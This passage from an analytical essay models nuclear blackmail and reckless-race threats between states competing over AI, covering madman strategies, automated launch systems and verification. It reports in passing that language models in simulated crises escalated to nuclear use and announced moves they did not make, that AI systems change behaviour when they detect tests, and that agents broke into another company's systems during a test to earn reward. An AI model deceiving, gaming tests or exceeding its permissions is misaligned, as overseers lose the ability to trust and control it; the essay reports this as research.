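Suppose the president gives in. He can order a halt in an afternoon, but proving it is harder. In 1962 American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles on the decks of departing ships, but a halted training run looks much the same from the air as an active one. The trailing state would want to keep its forces on alert until its inspectors were satisfied. If that took eight weeks at a 2% weekly risk of war, the chance of disaster after conceding would be about 15%, and yielding would be worth about 60 to the president instead of 70. Holding out for the 26 weeks he needs is worth about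 59. The threat would then lose nearly all its force, because conceding would be barely better for him than refusing.

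## Madman strategies and automated launch

Brinkmanship only partly helps a ruler who would rather lose the race than carry out his threat, because somebody usually still has to decide to launch. He could instead persuade his rival that he doesn't weigh consequences, or automate the decision so that nobody weighs them. Both methods are meant to raise q, the rival's estimate of the chance that he will act, while X stays below L.

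### Ellsberg's argument and its weak point

Daniel Ellsberg argued that seeming mad can help a blackmailer in *The Political Uses of Madness*, a 1959 lecture from the same series as his analysis of blackmail. A victim may give in to a threat that no sensible person would carry out if he thinks the blackmailer might not be sensible. Suppose the leading state is sure that the losing state's ruler would back down if sane and strike if mad. If resisting the threat would gain the leading state 10 units in the first case and lose it 90 in the second, it should concede once it sees more than a 10% chance that the ruler is mad.

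Ellsberg's main example was Hitler, who took the Rhineland in 1936 and Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 without a war, although some of his own generals thought the gambles reckless. Hitler really was rash, and his reputation for it helped him.

A sane ruler can gain by acting mad, but his rival knows this. Suppose 2% of rulers in this position really are mad, and all of them rant about nuclear war. If 5% of the sane ones do the same, a ranting ruler has a 29% chance of being mad. If 20% of them do, the chance falls to about 9%, and the leading state should ignore him. The strategy is already famous, and it gets weaker as more rulers learn about it.

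### Nixon's alert of October 1969

According to a memoir by his aide H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he might do anything to end the war. Nixon called this the "Madman Theory", which gave the strategy its name.

In 1969 Nixon warned North Vietnam that he would use great force if the peace talks had made no progress by 1 November. He then dropped the planned attack, partly because of protests at home, and tried to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring Hanoi. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) reconstructs what happened. For more than two weeks in October, American nuclear forces around the world raised their readiness, and near the end bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. Even senior commanders didn't know the purpose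 of the orders, which called for steps that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not.

Soviet intelligence probably noticed the alert, but Sagan and Suri found no sign that it changed Soviet policy on Vietnam, and Hanoi did not give way. Moscow had to guess what the alert was about, and after that year's border fighting with China, Soviet officers could have taken it as a warning not to attack the Chinese. Nixon's behaviour may have made more of an impression. On 20 October he lectured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about Vietnam, and Dobrynin reported to Moscow that the president seemed unable to control himself on the subject.

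Nixon's madman strategy failed partly because he wanted to look dangerous to Moscow and normal at home. A ruler who controls his country's press could do this more easily. But he would still have to tell his rival what he wanted, and a clear demand with a deadline would make him look calculating.

### Which kinds of madness help

Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), argues that scholars had lumped together very different reputations for madness. A ruler may seem to calculate normally but have extreme preferences, or may seem not to calculate at all, and either impression can be limited to one situation or cover everything the ruler does. She thinks extreme preferences in one situation help most in bargaining, and illustrates this with case studies of Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi.

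Hitler's career shows why the difference matters. In 1938 the British government could believe that he cared enough about the Sudeten Germans to fight for them and would be satisfied once he had them. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, where few Germans lived. Britain concluded that no concession would satisfy him and guaranteed Poland's independence.

Four cases can illustrate a theory but can't show how often madness works. In a later statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus found that a reputation for madness made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general and helped in crises only under some conditions.

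Joshua Schwartz tested the madman strategy with survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). Experiments avoid a problem with historical cases, where rulers who seem mad also differ from other rulers in many other ways. He found that perceived madness gave a ruler limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significantly hurt his standing with his own public, which might cancel the gains. Public disapproval would probably matter less to the rulers of China or Russia than to an American president. But officials who think their ruler has gone mad have a good reason to remove him, and Chinese and Russian rulers have to fear that more than public disapproval.

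### Whether a madman would stop

A ruler mad enough to start a nuclear war over AI might start one even if the leading state concedes. The 10% threshold for conceding assumes that a mad ruler would strike if, and only if, the leading state defied him. If he would still strike half the time after a concession, the threshold rises to 18%, and if he would strike nine times out of ten, it rises to 53%. If he would strike regardless, the leading state gains nothing by conceding.

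A reputation for general instability can also make the leading state more determined to remove the ruler. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq argued that Saddam Hussein could not be reliably deterred. In an AI race, such a reputation would raise u, the chance that the winner uses its advantage to destroy the regime. If it raises the sceptic's u from 0.4 to 0.7, his L falls from 80 to 65. Defeat is then more dangerous for him, which makes his threat a little more believable.

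A regime desperate about AI would probably resemble McManus's most useful type of madman, since it would care enormously about one issue and calculate normally about everything else. But such a ruler is sane and simply has a very low L. He needs to convince his rival of this, and calmly explaining why he expects not to survive defeat would work better than ranting.

China's rulers would find it difficult to play the madman. They have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and have been publicly calm about superintelligence, so Washington might think a sudden panic over an American training run was faked. Putin has more of a reputation for taking risks, but he has made nuclear threats over Ukraine that he did not carry out.

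### Threats that are costly to take back

A sane ruler can also commit himself to a threat by making it in public. In a 1994 article, James Fearon called the punishment that rulers suffer at home when they make a threat and then back down "audience costs". These costs make backing down less attractive. They also separate serious rulers from bluffers, since a bluffer has more to fear from making a threat he doesn't intend to carry out.

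In survey experiments by Michael Tomz (2007), Americans' disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for a president who threatened to stop an invasion and then did nothing than for one who stayed out from the start. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) similarly found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but somewhat approved of vague threats that were not carried out.

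In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), Scott Sagan worried that even vague nuclear threats could bind a president. The United States had hinted that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. If the hints failed to deter an attack, the president might feel forced to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation, even if he had never meant to.

In 2023, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested whether Americans would punish a president for not carrying out a nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that respondents did so when the threat was explicit but not when it was ambiguous. A leader who wants to be bound by a threat therefore has to say exactly what he will do. Most leaders avoid this because they want to keep their options open.

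Audience costs are also far too small to make a suicidal threat believable on their own. The alarmed ruler values losing the race at 19 and a nuclear strike at 2, so he would prefer to strike only if backing down took away more than about nine tenths of what defeat leaves him. An angry public might do that to a ruler who was about to fall anyway, but in most other cases the ruler would accept the humiliation.

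### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would set off enough bombs to destroy all human life if the enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine did well on most of these but failed on control, because a single mistake would kill everyone. He used the idea mainly to show that a deterrent can be too strong.

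Once a machine that nobody can stop is running, X is irrelevant. The ruler still has to decide whether to switch it on, but that is a much easier decision than whether to launch a strike. Suppose the alarmed ruler believes the machine would certainly fire if his rival refused to give in. He gets 100 if the rival gives in and 2 if the rival refuses, compared with 19 for losing the race (L). He should switch the machine on if he sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will give in. A 10% chance that the machine goes off by mistake raises this threshold only to 19%. For the sceptic, whose L is 80, the threshold is 80% without the risk of a mistake and 88% with it.

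A ruler who would never order a strike himself might switch on a machine that could order one. If the alarmed ruler puts his country first and values national ruin at −100, he needs about a 60% chance of success. This would be an enormous gamble, though desperate rulers have taken such gambles before.

#### What Perimeter did

The closest real system is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In the usual account, officers had to switch it on during a crisis. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any and could not reach the country's rulers, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, who could use special rockets to send the order to the missile forces.

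Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but left the final decision to a person. Horowitz compares it with an American emergency message system that delivered the launch order automatically once a person started it.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which would make no sense for a system meant to frighten an enemy. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which satirizes such secrecy, the Soviets build a doomsday machine but delay announcing it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson gave one explanation in 2009, that Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviets themselves. A ruler who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to launch at the first warning.

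Perimeter was meant to launch only in response to a nuclear attack, and a threat to retaliate is credible even without automation. It is therefore poor evidence about a system that would start a nuclear war because a rival kept training an AI.

### Testing automated threats on the British

The best evidence about automated threats comes from three experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must defend as a fellow NATO member. All participants first read that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but had not mentioned nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO carried out such strikes.

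In one form of the explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, included 800 members of the British public, about half of whom saw each form of the explicit threat. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it was 35% after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%.

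Automation also raised the perceived risk. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide, and they put the chance of a mistaken launch over 13 points higher. Among those who read about the automated system, 20% strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

The first study made the difference between the two threats very clear by saying that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, though a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement and its counterpart for the second study, which surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable. It also seemed to make people less willing to defy Putin, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

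In October 2024 they put the second version to 117 members of the British Parliament, all of whom saw all three threats.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if defied | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

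Automation barely changed how likely the MPs thought a nuclear strike was or how much they feared an accident. But it cut their support for defying Putin by about 9 percentage points compared with the threat that left the launch decision to him.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this odd combination. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an untried technology, and so more careful. Or they may have thought it easier to tell voters that they had backed down from a machine than from a person. If the second explanation is right, an automated threat can succeed without raising q, because conceding to it is less embarrassing. That could matter in an AI race, where a president who privately wants to slow down might welcome an excuse.

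The MPs' probabilities are hard to take literally. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 39% and still leaned towards defiance. By the earlier formula, defiance makes sense only if abandoning Estonia would be at least 39% as bad as a nuclear attack on Europe. The MPs may have believed this, or they may have given a high number because the question made nuclear war vivid. They also knew that choosing defiance in their answers would have no consequences for them.

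The public results have a similar weakness, but the differences between groups are more reliable than the numbers themselves because participants were randomly assigned to the threats they saw. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that explicit threats work better than vague ones, and weaker evidence that automation makes explicit threats more effective.

Explicit threats also did some harm to the state that made them. After these threats, the British public saw Russia as more dangerous, was keener on higher military spending and was less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons than after the vague warning. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen these reactions. A trailing state might accept them, since it needs a concession within months and a rival's new weapons would take years to arrive.

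### Why an AI race is harder to automate

In the survey, the machine's trigger is something radar can detect. A trailing state that wants its rival to stop an AI project has no such trigger, because no sensor can detect whether a company has stopped its research. The state's ruler could build a machine that launches on a set date unless he confirms that the rival has complied. But he can stop the launch by sending a false confirmation at the last minute, and his rival will expect him to.

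An override creates the same difficulty in any automated system. A ruler who leaves it out risks a war over a faulty sensor, but if he includes it, he keeps the choice that automation was supposed to remove. He could claim to have no override, but the leading state can't easily check, because, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. The survey's scenario simply said that Western intelligence had confirmed the automation. A real ruler would have to show his enemy how his launch system works, which would also show the enemy how to attack it.

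Automated launch is especially dangerous against a rival with better AI. In a series of war games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), many players who learned of a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network chose to exploit it. A state behind in AI would entrust its survival, and everyone else's, to software that its rival is better equipped to break into or feed false data.

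False alarms would make the threat less useful as well as more dangerous. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was an error and reported a malfunction. An automatic launch system would have no officer to make that judgement. AI might recognise missiles better than the software of 1983, but engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. If such a system had a 0.5% chance of a mistaken launch each week, the chance of a war within six months would be about 12%, even if the leading state complied with every demand.

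#### Who might do it anyway

Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states insecure enough to be tempted by automation. He also thinks autocrats especially want it because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and the weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to automate the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are the least likely to do so. In China, authority over nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. These requests might not include secret projects, but they suggest that China has other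 priorities.

Both arguments can be right, because an autocrat could keep the decision to strike for himself but replace the officers who might refuse his order with machines. Suppose the leading state sees a 15% chance that he orders a strike and a 60% chance that his officers obey. It then estimates q, the probability of a strike, at 9% and continues. If machines are certain to carry out the order, q rises to 15% and the leading state should concede. This kind of automation is more likely than automating the decision itself, because it also appeals to rulers who do not want to commit themselves to striking.

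### Language models in simulated crises

A government that handed a nuclear crisis to today's AI would get something less predictable than Kahn's machine. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) play the rulers of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to the survival of a regime. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

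At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats mostly failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves, a category that included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18% of moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

Gemini played the madman, describing its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with over 70% for Claude and GPT-5.2. In one game it threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's cities rather than accept obsolescence, declaring that "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 did not give in and won. Against the other models, Gemini won four of its twelve games. Claude won eight, mostly by doing what it had announced in small matters and then escalating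 further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It was cautious without one and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because a simulated accident raised a lower choice to that level, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

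The rules alone could have produced what looks like a ruler becoming reckless as defeat approaches. Payne gave territory to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a big enough lead ended the game. A player who used nuclear weapons on the last turn would not have to deal with the aftermath. Conceding brought no comparable reward. The instructions also described one of the two rulers as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so some of Gemini's madman behavior came from its assigned role.

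Real rulers can die in the wars they start, and they have families, rivals and officers who may refuse an order. Payne suggests that fear may have helped keep people from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and that models may lack it. In an earlier study he mentions, by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. So the games are weak evidence about what Beijing or Moscow would do. They are not strong evidence about the models either, because there were only 21 games and newer versions may play differently.

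Delegating a threat to a machine may not deter a rival that relies on similar systems for advice, because those systems may recommend escalation. The strategy assumes that the rival will take fright and stop.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Most nuclear powers that have spoken on the subject reject automated launch. Horowitz lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 calls for human control. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle of human control in November 2024. Russia, which has reportedly kept its Perimeter system, is not on Horowitz's list.

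These promises are still vague. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account. A president who has five minutes to decide and approves whatever a computer recommends would still technically be in the loop. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome for governments to act. Kimball would like a formal commitment, preferably binding, and regular reports by each military on how it uses AI in nuclear operations. He sees little progress in talks between Washington and either Beijing or Moscow since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

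Horowitz adds that the states least confident in their ability to retaliate, which have the most to gain from an automatic trigger, may be the least willing to sign a promise not to automate launch. Inspectors would also struggle to find forbidden code in a launch system. But a state can't frighten its rival with a machine that the rival doesn't know about. To use automated launch as a threat over AI, a ruler would have to announce it, publicly breaking the promise. Such promises are therefore more useful against this blackmail than against a secret system like Perimeter.

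## Threatening to race recklessly

A trailing state could also endanger everyone without using a weapon. It could warn that its developers will skip most of their safety work and release whatever they can build first unless the leading state halts development or shares the technology. Skipping that work saves time, so the trailing state might still catch up. But it also raises the chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control, which would threaten both states equally.

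Developers already have trouble controlling their systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards an AI for what it does and reveals little about why, so a system may behave differently once people start using it. The newest systems can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates AI, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn a reward. Finding and fixing such behaviour takes time that a state in a hurry may not want to spend.

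A ruler would find this threat easier to carry out than a threat of nuclear attack. He would only have to approve a shorter testing schedule, he wouldn't have to fear nuclear retaliation, and he might win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

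### When recklessness beats defeat

Suppose a reckless race gives the trailing state a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 100 to its ruler, and a 30% chance of a global catastrophe, which is worth 0. In the remaining 40% of cases it loses anyway. The value of carrying out the threat is then

X = 30 + 0.4L.

The alarmed ruler values losing (L) at 19 and the reckless race at 37.6, so he would rather race than lose, which makes his threat believable. The sceptic values losing at 80 and the race at 62, and would rather lose.

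More generally, if w is the chance of winning and c the chance of catastrophe, a reckless race beats defeat when

w/c > L/(100 − L).

For the alarmed ruler, the right-hand side is about 0.23, so even with a 30% risk of catastrophe he needs only a 7% chance of winning. The sceptic would need a chance of winning four times as large as the risk of catastrophe.

This comparison assumes that a careful race is hopeless. If careful work still gave the trailing state a 10% chance of winning, a ruler with an L of 45 would prefer it (50.5) to recklessness (48), although he would prefer recklessness to certain defeat (45). The alarmed ruler would still cut corners, but a ruler who puts his country first would not. If he values a catastrophe at −100, the reckless race is worth 0.4L to him, which is always less than L.

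The leading state also has to decide how likely the trailing state must be to carry out its threat before conceding makes sense. Suppose the leading state's president values winning at 100, conceding at 70, losing to the trailing state at 25 and a catastrophe at 0. Pressing on against a reckless rival is worth 47.5 to him, because he still wins 40% of the time. He should therefore concede only if he thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to race recklessly. If the trailing state were threatening certain catastrophe instead, 30% would be enough. A threat to race recklessly is more believable than a nuclear threat, but it also has to be more believable to work, because a reckless race does less harm on average.

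### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses only its level of safety, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. An L of 19 corresponds to an enmity of 0.81, and an L of 80 to an enmity of 0.2.

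Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Its rival can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which its rival gains nothing by undercutting it. That level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

If Δ is 0.3 and both teams have an enmity of 0.81, the top team's safety is only 0.37, so disaster follows 63% of the time. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.07. It would then have a 7% chance of winning without a disaster, and that is worth no more to it than losing. If the enmity is 0.2, the top team can be completely safe and still win.

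In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team never wins and never causes the disaster, but its ability to cut corners is enough to make the top team cut them. This is discouraging for a trailing state that wants a concession, but the result depends on the choices the model allows. Teams can choose only how careful to be, so the top team cannot offer a deal. Cutting corners also directly increases a team's speed in the model, and the danger is lower when capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

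They also find that information makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, in a race where differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both.

Later work is more mixed. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024), states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while overestimating a rival can lead a state to neglect safety. A trailing state that makes this threat wants its rival to believe the gap is small. If it exaggerates how close it is, it may make the race more dangerous without gaining a concession.

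*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that takes place over time. Two states gain knowledge at unpredictable moments, and in each period they decide whether to use the technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that knows more can use the same version more safely, and one that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

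The trailing state waits if the rivalry is moderate or its technology is too weak. It gambles if the rivalry is bitter and its technology has a reasonable chance of working. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the trailing state can then get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, so the danger comes from a runner who can still win but only by taking a short cut.

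They assume that a disaster is always worse than losing, so no state gambles without some prospect of victory. They also assume that a trailing state can still win, since its technology may work no matter how much its rival knows. If the leading state could rule out such a win, the trailing state would have no reason to gamble.

In the model, safety research can also backfire. Suppose the leading state shares safety methods that cut the risk of catastrophe in a reckless race from 30% to 6%, leave the chance of winning at 30%, and turn the avoided catastrophes into ordinary defeats. The reckless race is now worth 81.2 to the sceptic, slightly more than losing, so he starts to race and the help raises the risk from zero to 6%. The alarmed ruler was going to race anyway, so the same help cuts the risk by four fifths.

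### When the shared danger cancels out

In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, a shared danger does not restrain the two states, however large it is. The first state to deploy the AI takes the whole prize, but a disaster hits both equally, so it cancels out when a state compares finishing first with finishing second.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 5 units, and a disaster does 100 units of harm to each state. A state that only wants to avoid coming second will deploy once the prize is worth more than 10, because a 50% chance of winning 10 covers the cost of deployment. But deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 110. The paper calls the range between 10 and 110 the "suicide region", in which both states race to deploy an AI although each expects to lose by it. A worse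 disaster makes this region larger. If the harm is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,010 while the lower one stays at 10.

In a nuclear standoff with the same numbers, a state would weigh the full damage against attacking. It would strike first only if the prize were more than 110, or more than 1,010 with the larger disaster.

The cancellation depends on the danger being the same whether or not the trailing state races. Suppose the leading state's own project carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a reckless race by the trailing state would leave the total risk at 30%. Accepting defeat is then worth only 56 to the sceptic, because there is a 30% chance that his regime does not survive. Racing recklessly is still worth 62, so even the sceptic would race.

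But the leading state would then gain no safety by making concessions to the trailing state's ruler. His recklessness works as a threat of catastrophe only if it adds to the danger, and the more it adds, the more reason he has to hold back. So the suicide region better explains why states might race recklessly than how a state could gain by threatening to.

Other researchers are more hopeful about restraint. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from an uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the period before a race begins, when each state can still hope that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect others to. If this is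 right, a trailing state that offers to stop if the leader also stops may well be sincere.

### A threat or a warning

A state that will race recklessly whatever its rival does can only warn its rival, not threaten it. The rival may prepare for the worst, but a concession would not change the state's behavior. To have leverage, the trailing state must be willing to stop racing recklessly if it gets what it wants.

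To stop the ruler from racing, a deal must therefore be worth more to him than X. The alarmed ruler values the reckless race at 37.6, so a deal worth 60 stops him. A deal worth 30 does not, although it is better than the defeat he was facing. He would take whatever it offered and keep racing. The leading state may find this hard to accept, since it has to compensate him for his chance of winning as well as for what he stands to lose. Assurance is thus a problem even when the ruler is sane, because he may prefer to keep racing, whereas the madman might have been unable to stop.

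The deal can also make racing more attractive. Suppose the leading state shares its best models, which raises the trailing state's chance of winning a reckless race to 60%, with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of losing. The race is now worth 63.8 to the alarmed ruler, so the deal, worth 60, no longer keeps him from racing. Sharing the profits from AI would be less risky than sharing the means to build it.

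Paying the trailing state not to race is difficult, however. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that once the leading state is far enough ahead, its rival can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A trailing state that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the trailing state can take the money and keep racing. The paper proposes that the leading state share some of its discoveries while the trailing state gives up the most dangerous line of research. The trailing state can then still resume the race, which gives the leading state a reason to honour the bargain. When the prize for winning is large, such a deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

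Stafford and Trager's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also helped limit the spread. The treaty also required less of states than an AI agreement would, since a country that stayed non-nuclear did not have to fear that a rival would soon be able to disarm everyone else.

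The suicide-region model suggests that the second-place state's share of the prize might have to be very large. With a disaster cost of 100, that state would need about 48% of the prize for both states to wait as long as would be best for their combined welfare. A leading state seems very unlikely to give that much to a rival that had just threatened it.

### Checking that the race has stopped

A trailing state can promise to halt its project or to return to careful work, and a halt is easier to check. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has historically succeeded under these conditions. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that a giant training run had ended.

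Care is much harder to observe. Developers can use the same chips to train a system and to test it. A company can run every test on the inspectors' list and ignore the results, or work carefully on one project while another team neglects safety. Even an honest developer can't prove that its AI is safe if the AI might behave well only when it detects a test. Inspectors would need access to the models and the staff who work on them, and the trailing state might reasonably suspect that some of the inspectors were spies.

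This problem begins before any deal. A state that quietly cuts its safety work may gain speed, but it gains no leverage unless its rival notices. It could publicly dismiss its safety researchers, but its rival would not know whether they were continuing the same work elsewhere.

If the two sides agree to halt, a generous deal can make up for weak inspections. Because the leading state has stopped, a secret reckless race by the trailing state might have a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of failure. That gamble is worth about 62 to the alarmed ruler. If inspectors catch him in time, he loses the deal and is back at 19. If the deal is worth 60 to him, a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter him from cheating. If it is worth 45, he would cheat unless the chance was at least 39%.

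Stafford and Trager also conclude that bargains over technology can survive imperfect monitoring. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this solves the longer-term problem. States may not accept the monitoring an agreement requires, and better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Good monitoring can also increase the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers hardware that tracks computing, independent safety audits, and rules requiring developers to understand how their systems work. Early in a race, these measures should calm both sides because each can see that the other is years from finishing. Near the end, they may show the trailing state that it is about to lose, and it may respond by immediately deploying an unsafe system.

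### How far behind is too far

A state that is far behind can't add much danger by racing recklessly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the second team has no reason to cut safety once the gap between the teams is as large as the enmity between them. The trailing state in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives up.

The alarmed ruler needs a 7% chance of winning to justify a 30% risk of catastrophe. If cutting corners gave him only a 3% chance, he would do better to accept defeat. But a weaker AI would probably also be less dangerous. With a 3% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe, the reckless race is worth 20.5 to him, so he would still carry out his threat. Pressing on against him is worth about 93 to the leading state's president, who therefore has no reason to give up 30 to prevent the race, even though the distant state's threat is credible.

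It is hard to say how far behind China is in 2026. President Trump insists that the United States leads China "and all others", but he would have political reasons to say so whether or not it was true. Rendall and colleagues describe measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, and AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count. Some of the analysts they cite think espionage could soon erase any lead. Washington has also repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. This should help Chinese developers keep up.

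Other evidence suggests a widening gap. AI coding agents are already crucial to building new AI, and if this work starts to accelerate itself, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. China is probably close enough now for its recklessness to matter, as DeepSeek's surprise success in 2025 suggests, but it might no longer be close enough a year or two after AI begins to improve itself quickly. A threat to race recklessly, like a nuclear threat, may therefore be believable only during part of the race.

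A deal with one trailing state would also leave other developers free to cut corners on safety. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably nowhere near success. But each additional developer that could cause a catastrophe makes a deal with a single rival less worthwhile for the leading state.

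### A ruler who doubts the danger

Racing recklessly looks much better to a ruler who doesn't believe an AI could escape control. He might put the risk of catastrophe at 2% instead of 30% and still see a 30% chance of winning.

| Value of losing (L) | Risk of catastrophe he expects | Value of racing (X) | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30% | 37.6 | Races unless a deal is worth more than 37.6 |
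| 80 | 30% | 62 | Accepts defeat |
| 19 | 2% | 42.9 | Races unless a deal is worth more than 42.9 |
| 80 | 2% | 84.4 | Races unless a deal is worth more than 84.4 |

A ruler with little to fear from defeat now races as well. His recklessness is entirely believable, but he thinks he is just working faster. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, so he isn't deliberately threatening one. The leading state could still try to buy him off, but a deal worth 60 would no longer be enough.

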